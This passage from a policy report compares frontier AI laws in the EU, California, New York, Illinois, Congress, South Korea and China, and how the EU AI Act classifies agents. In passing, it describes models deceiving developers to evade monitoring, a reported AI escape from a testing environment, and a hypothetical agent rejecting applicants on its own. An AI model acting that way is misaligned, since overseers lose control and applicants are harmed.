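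The main criticism of the chapter is that companies set their own risk limits, since the Code requires measurable tiers but does not specify them. One developer could accept a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a major cyberattack, while another could insist on one in a hundred thousand. Both could follow the procedure and release models with very different levels of risk. Because risk estimates may be purely qualitative, the AI Office might not notice the difference.

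Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such wide discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. GovAI finds a similar problem in biology, where companies' results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that evaluations pay less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which give selected users different access from the general public, such as access to the unfiltered version in the cyber example.

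Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. The claim about disclosure seems too strong for signatories, which have to justify their risk criteria and describe how they decided to go ahead, though they give those reasons mainly to the AI Office. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let outsiders compare them without requiring every company to choose the same way.

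The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting do not answer this criticism directly in the statement they published with the chapter. They write that the chapter required "difficult trade-offs" and had to respect legal constraints, but they still consider it the best framework of its kind in the world. They recommend reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In the recitals, they describe the search for effective safety methods as an evolving challenge. Their implied defence is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to set a sound numerical limit in the Code, and that a poor one would have been hard to remove.

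That is a reasonable argument for letting companies decide the details of tests, but a weaker one for letting them set the risk limit. How much risk the public should bear is partly a political question that better testing will not resolve.

The Code limits this discretion in some ways. A framework must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. A company that falls well behind its rivals is therefore in breach, although the baseline still comes largely from the industry. The AI Office can also reject a company's justification, but it needs experts who understand the tests. The chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and pay much more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

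### How company frameworks score

Many developers had frameworks before the duties began. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. It also found that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world effects.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these documents on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power rather than from the Code. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The researchers gave quotations and reasons for each company's score on each criterion, 780 scores in all.

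Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using methods their competitors had already adopted. The gap between the median and this best combination was widest for the organisation of responsibility, at 20% against 75%. For risk analysis, the best combination reached only 39%, perhaps because the methods are less developed.

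The Code has a requirement for each of the main weaknesses:

| Finding by Stelling and colleagues | Requirement in the Code |
|---|---|
| Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates | Measurable tiers for the four specified risks, with a justification |
| Most scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks | Open-ended testing and a search for risks beyond the four |
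| Safeguards against loss of control were mostly plans for research | Safeguards for each tier, including for loss of control |
| The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero | Someone responsible for support and monitoring; in the Code's arrangement, a separate executive |
| Some commitments became weaker without a clear explanation | A changelog with reasons |

The study is good evidence that companies' published commitments were vague in 2025. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. But the researchers checked only whether a commitment was present, not its quality or whether the company kept it, and a company may do more than it publishes.

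A low score is therefore not evidence of a breach of Article 55. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is a closer match to the law. It compares public documents from more than a dozen companies with the Code's third draft, measure by measure, but it contains no scores or judgments about compliance, and the final Code differs from that draft. The AI Office receives the signatories' unredacted frameworks and could score them against the final Code, but it must keep the signatories' trade secrets confidential.

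## 2025 and 2026: Laws on frontier developers outside the EU

### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first American statute on the safety of the largest AI models. The Hill reported that the bill would have required developers to test these models before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024), developers would also have had to determine that the models could not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers could have been liable for severe harm, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them.

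Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, he objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, regardless of whether the use involved a high-risk setting or critical decisions. He also wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so focusing on size could give the public "a false sense of security".

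The first objection repeats the EU's 2021 argument for regulating uses, which is weak for dangerous capabilities like those SB 1047 addressed. The second objection has held up better, because developers have since become good at building small models with the abilities of large ones. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left California with no rule for large or small ones.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi writes that most of the bill's safeguards required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. California enacted similar requirements a year after the veto.

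### SB 53: disclosure instead of liability

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), still uses training compute to determine which models it covers, so it does not resolve his objection to regulating models by size. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

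SB 1047 would have required covered developers to judge whether their models were too dangerous, and they could have faced lawsuits if a model went on to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 instead requires them to publish how they make that judgment and to follow what they publish. A company that the threshold covers by mistake therefore faces mostly extra paperwork, which makes a crude threshold easier to defend.

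The developer in the example has no duties under SB 53, because its model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold of 10^26. If it trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue of $2 billion, it becomes a large frontier developer.

The Act's duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover the recruitment assistant wrongly rejecting thousands of older applicants.

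The developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Act sets no minimum for any of these topics. A company could define its thresholds so loosely that no model ever reached them. But once it has published a framework, failing to follow it is a violation. A promise that was voluntary in 2024 is now enforceable, which also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

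**Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all this in the system card or model card it would probably publish anyway.

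The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

**Internal use.** Suppose the developer uses its new model to write its own code for six months before selling the model. It does not have to issue a transparency report during that time, because the Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks.

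This is the most original part of the law, because a rule that starts at release would not cover those six months. The word "any" weakens it, because a developer that assesses little has little to summarise.

**Incident reports.** The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

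- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

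The list is narrow because only the fourth item can apply before anyone is hurt. Under the first item, a developer would not have to report a theft of model weights if nobody had yet been harmed, whereas signatories of the EU's Code have five days to report such a theft.

**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish or silence employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

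These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. This is a serious limit because SB 53 does not require audits, and staff are the people most likely to know that a company is ignoring its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish its report and disclose incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. For the developer in the example, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 3% of annual revenue, or about $60 million.

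### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced its text before the law took effect. The amended version (New York State Senate, 2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

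Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the third of these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing the same core template. The table compares a large frontier developer's duties under each law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
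| Published framework | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review | Yes, with yearly review |
| Transparency report | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
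| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for incidents |
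| Seeks penalties in court | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 the developer learns that its new model has deceived the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning and to California by 16 March. It will probably write one report and send it to all three states on Thursday.

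New York has the strongest regulator of the three states. Its new office can write rules, and the Act expressly allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about which federal reporting standards it will accept in place of its own. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them, a difference that a court could treat as meaningful.

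A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names its main owners and three people the state can contact, and the developer pays a share of the office's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid share. This resembles a licence, but the developer only has to file and pay, not show that its model is safe. *The Paypers* reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration.

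**The Illinois audit.** The Illinois audit has no equivalent in the other two states, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how it works:

1. The developer hires an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.
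2. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have, or hire, people who understand the safety of frontier models.
3. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that it reads them on the premises and takes no notes.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance.
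5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not the safety of the model. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore get a clean report. This is a real possibility, since published frameworks scored poorly in 2025. Still, the auditor can learn whether staff actually do what the framework describes, which nobody outside the company can find out under the other two laws.

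Illinois requires transparency reports from 2027, and these must summarise risk assessments made under the company's framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. This gap will affect few large developers because California already requires a framework.

The first version of the Illinois bill to pass a chamber of the General Assembly gives employees protections much like California's. It also bars local governments from regulating frontier models, so Chicago, for example, could not pass its own law.

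Some New York legislators want to go further. One bill, which the State Senate sent to committee, would have outside verifiers check whether large developers comply with their frameworks. Another would direct the state to set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) recorded it as still in committee after its introduction in May. Minimum standards would fix the main weakness of all three laws, but officials would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the EU has so far left to companies.

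### The federal bills

Congress had passed no equivalent law by 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Such a federal override of state law is called preemption. States could still have regulated how people use models.

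Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks similar to those the state laws require, with the same definition of catastrophic risk. The penalties would have been much higher, at up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated it as one violation. The draft would also have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing centre, into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

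Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would enforce the national standards. Roll Call notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have preempted California's law on training data summaries. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists opponents of the draft from industry, civil society and labour.

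Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes its main parts:

- It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a number that officials could change by rule.
- An under secretary in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no state has done.
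- Large developers would publish a framework and report incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports.
- The very largest developers would hire independent verifiers that the federal government licenses.

The bill would cover developers based on their spending on AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this test in 2025. It would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which the state laws treat as small. The bill would also license verifiers, an improvement on Illinois, where the developer picks an auditor and the government does not check the auditor's competence in advance.

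In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser welcomed its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions but wanted some improvements to the text. Another supporter, in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

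Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design those models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

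The Senate draft is the closest of these proposals to SB 1047, because it concerns whether a model is safe and not only what the company discloses about it. According to ARI, the Trump administration was already preventing releases on unspecified criteria, so a statutory power to block models may be a smaller step than it sounds. Under a statute with a right of appeal, developers would at least know what the government can do and have a way to contest it.

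News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September, Congress looked unlikely to act before the midterm elections. In November, plans in the House would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. Illinois could then presumably keep its annual audit even if Congress required none.

### One national rule or several state laws

The argument for a single federal rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily sell a safer version in Illinois than in Indiana, so the strictest state in effect regulates everyone, including people who had no vote there. Catastrophic harm would also cross state borders, and the federal government knows more about weapons and foreign hackers than a state emergency office does. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, presented the bill as an alternative to fifty different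 sets of rules.

The three state laws passed so far share their definitions and thresholds. A developer can satisfy nearly all of their requirements by following the strictest version of each, which means reporting within 72 hours, registering every year and hiring an auditor. The burden of conflicting laws is mostly predicted, based on what legislatures might do next. That prediction is reasonable given the bills pending in New York, but it is hard to justify removing the existing laws because of it.

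The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed similar ones. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he argued that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. Brad Carson of ARI told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, so that states could not respond to new harms. States can also try ideas that others later copy. Illinois put independent audits into law a few weeks before they appeared in the FRONTIER Act.

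The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a more practical problem with the June draft. Congress can override state laws in a day, but the federal system that would replace them depends on test methods, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors that do not yet exist. Developing these would take years, and in the meantime there might be no working law at either the state or federal level.

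This seems the best argument against the June draft, and it would apply to any bill that removed state laws on the day it passed. Congress could answer it by letting each state duty lapse only when an equivalent federal duty is in force. The states have already drafted similar provisions. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole Act, as long as the federal rule also requires comparable audits.

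As of December 2026, none of the federal proposals is law. California's SB 53 has applied for almost a year, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have to prepare for all three. California also sued OpenAI in November.

### South Korea: duties for use and size in one statute

Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates both uses of AI and very large models, but it is much shorter and its penalties are far lower.

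The safety duties in Article 32 apply to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations, the same as the American threshold, and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

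Unlike the American states, South Korea does not limit these duties to a list of catastrophes, so the ministry could ask about other kinds of harm. But Article 32 does not require companies to publish a framework, as California's law does, so researchers and journalists who want to compare companies' promises depend on what the ministry chooses to release.

The Act also regulates "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including health care, energy, lending and hiring. These rules would apply to the software firm that makes the recruitment assistant if it sold the product in South Korea. The firm would have to manage risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, arrange human oversight and keep records. Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, must tell users in advance that the product uses it and label the output.

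The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any for at least a year. A company that breaches Article 32 is fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the breach. The fine is trivial for a developer with $2 billion in revenue, so the ministry's influence will depend on its orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

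### China: duties for services offered to the public

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI models without offering them to the public are exempt.

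In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. A 2024 technical document describes the assessment. The provider has people check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then tests the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and with at least 500 more that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of that second set.

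A regulator can check these numerical pass marks, which the EU and American laws lack. But they mostly measure content, so a model could get a perfect score and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", and political censorship is one of the system's purposes.

The second set of rules, the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, took effect in September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on content that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

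### Four cases under the three designs

The table applies the rules to four cases. It leaves aside other laws, such as those on discrimination, medical products or cybersecurity.

| Case | American state frontier laws | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer uses a model above 10^26 FLOP only inside the company | Framework, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Probably nothing, because the Act covers companies that provide AI to others | Nothing |
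| A chatbot with millions of users runs on a small model that imitates a large one | Nothing | Notice to users and labels | Security assessment, filing and labels |
| A hotel chain uses the recruitment assistant | Nothing | High-impact duties | Nothing, unless applicants who chat with it count as the public |
| A company sells a small, specialised biology model to laboratories | Nothing | No Article 32 duties | Nothing, unless the public can use it |

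The main advantage of the American laws is that they cover models before public release. Developers now use their most capable models internally for months, often to build the next model, so a regulator that waits for a public service will learn of problems late. China's rules are stronger on public services that use little compute. Chinese authorities learn about a popular chatbot of this kind before it opens to the public, while California would learn nothing about it under SB 53.

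The biology model is close to the case Newsom described in his 2024 veto. Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover it would also cover hundreds of harmless models. A separate threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, would be more precise, but none of the three state laws has one.

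## 2026: How EU law classifies agents and divides responsibility for them

The EU AI Act never mentions agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that lawmakers left them out deliberately, defining an AI system by what it does so that they would not have to rewrite the law whenever developers found a new way to build one. The draft European standards for high-risk systems don't treat agents as a category either.

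Agents easily fit the existing definition of an AI system. Article 3 describes a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The recruitment agent can work with or without a manager's confirmation, may remember which candidates managers preferred, and influences its environment when it books an interview.

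When an agent is built on another company's model, the EU AI Act regulates the two separately. Chapter V covers the model, and Chapter III covers the agent if it is high-risk. Chapter III puts most of the duties on the software firm that built the agent and a smaller set on the hotel chain that uses it.

Some rules apply even to agents that are not high-risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* cites the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

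### When an agent counts as high-risk

An agent is classified as high-risk under the same two tests as any other AI system: whether it is a regulated product that needs a third-party check, or a safety component of one, and whether its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these tests. The Commission published them on 19 May, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 July. It had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

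An agent with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category through an exemption that the Commission calls the filter. The agent must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
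- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The filter is not available to a system that profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their ability, reliability or behaviour. An agent that ranks applicants by suitability does this. The software firm also can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a manager approve every decision. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it exempted the firm from them.

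The European Commission gives many examples from recruitment. They show how the classification changes as a tool gets closer to judging people:

| What the tool does | Classification if sold on its own |
|---|---|
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Confirms that an applicant belongs to a professional body | Exempt |
| Books interviews and sends reminders | Exempt |
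| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt |
| Writes a job description and decides which qualifications are necessary | High-risk |
| Searches professional websites and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them | High-risk |

A recruitment agent may do all of these things. Without a further rule, the software firm could split it into seven small agents and claim the exemption for four of them. The draft therefore treats AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It expressly applies this rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The agent that books interviews is then part of a high-risk system, even though it would be exempt on its own.

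The draft is less clear about where such a system ends. Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. A calendar tool that receives only the names of people already chosen for interview would seem to qualify. But paragraph 90 denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Read literally, paragraph 90 would deny the exemption to the calendar tool too. It also refers to paragraph 72, which is about something else, so the missing condition may be careless drafting that the final version will correct.

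The single-system rule is a sensible response to evasion, but it does not identify the provider of the combined system. If the software firm sells all seven agents together, it is clearly the provider. If the hotel chain buys them from seven vendors and connects them itself, it has arguably developed a high-risk system for its own use, which would make it the provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain that may settle the question.

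A provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. Before selling the product, it must write down the product's intended purpose, which listed use is involved, which condition the product meets and why the product does not profile people. It must also register the product in the EU database, where a customer can look it up. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine it for misclassifying the product to avoid them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

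### An office assistant that sorts job applications

Suppose the hotel chain buys a general office assistant for all its staff, an agent that can read files, send emails and manage calendars. The human resources department gives it 900 applications and asks it to sort them into "interview", "maybe" and "reject".

Sorting applicants in this way is a high-risk use. It is harder to determine who has the provider's duties. Those duties would be a heavy burden for a hotel chain that thought it was buying office software.

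One answer is that the hotel chain becomes the provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its use and therefore defines its intended purpose. The law blog Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) likewise warns that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, even if it developed nothing itself.

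The Commission's draft treats the seller as the provider in many cases. Paragraph 12 covers systems whose sales material, terms and instructions present them as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The intended purpose of such a system includes those uses, so it is high-risk from the start. Article 25's rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so it does not turn the hotel chain from a deployer into the provider.

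Under the draft, the answer therefore depends largely on how the seller describes the product:

| The seller's materials | Likely provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Promote the assistant "for every task in every department" | Seller |
| Exclude recruitment in the terms of service, but show a recruiter ranking CVs on the website | Seller |
| Exclude recruitment clearly and consistently | Hotel chain, once it uses the assistant to sort applicants |

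DLA Piper recognises that paragraph 12 complicates its view and may set a high bar for sellers, many of which advertise their products for human resources or legal research. The statute better supports the Commission's reading because it defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, although a user can later change it, and counts promotional material as evidence of that purpose.

However, the draft gives a seller that wants to avoid the high-risk duties a strong reason to exclude every listed use in all its materials. An employer that ignored the exclusion would then become a provider, although it would know far less about the product than the seller. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to give a new one the necessary information and technical access, but not if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.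 The hotel chain would therefore be responsible for the system but might not get the documents it needs to comply.

Smaller uses of the assistant are harder to classify. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) considers a company whose recruiters rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. He finds it unclear whether the company becomes a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series, and such companies have an interest in the answer. His concern is still reasonable, because an employer can't easily monitor every question its staff ask an assistant.

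The Commission's examples suggest a line between preparatory work, such as converting CVs to a common format or sorting degrees into standard categories, and high-risk uses, such as comparing candidates with the job requirements in a way that affects who gets an interview. Summaries fall in between, because a model that leaves out a candidate's best qualification has influenced the decision without giving anyone a score.

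Agents add a case in which nobody chooses the high-risk use. Suppose a hotel manager tells the assistant to clear her inbox by Friday, and it rejects 25 of the 40 job applications there because the applicants seem underqualified. Schnurr writes that Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. If the seller marketed the assistant broadly, paragraph 12 would still make the seller responsible. But if the seller clearly excluded recruitment, it did not intend this use, and the hotel chain did not deliberately change the purpose. Nobody might then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the rejected applicants would have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

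### An agent sold for recruitment

The software firm's recruitment agent is a much easier case. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections as high-risk. The firm sells its agent for recruitment under its own name, so it is the provider and the hotel chain is the deployer. The model's developer does not become responsible for the agent just because the agent depends on the model.

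The hotel chain can still take over the provider's role by putting its own name or trademark on the agent, or by making a "substantial modification" to it. The one-third rule for modified models has no numerical equivalent for systems. A change to an agent's settings may be substantial even if it uses no training compute.

Under the Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions. The change must happen after the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the high-risk requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

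Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, adds their performance reviews and attendance records, and installs a feature that judges applicants from videos. If the original assessment did not cover these changes, they would likely count as a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

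He then changes the facts to show how quickly the answer becomes uncertain:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs.
- It retrains the system regularly on the last twelve months of applications, which slightly changes the results for different groups.
- It uses the vendor's own settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the score needed for the shortlist.
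- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the predictions.

In each case, much depends on what the original assessment covered. If the vendor tested the system for all kinds of vacancies and a wide range of settings, the retailer can make the first and third changes without becoming a provider. If the vendor tested only one configuration, the retailer takes a legal risk whenever it adjusts a setting. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how much to assess. A broad assessment costs more before sale, while a narrow one shifts some of the cost to customers. A hotel chain should therefore ask what the assessment covered before it compares prices.

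A general office assistant may have no such assessment. If the seller did not place it on the market as a high-risk system, an authority has no tested starting point to compare a later change against. It has to use marketing material and actual use to decide whether the purpose has changed.

### The assumptions behind the Act

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from the design of the law. The Act assumes that a product has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. They think these assumptions work for conventional AI, and arguably for chatbots, but not for agents that act and adapt by themselves.

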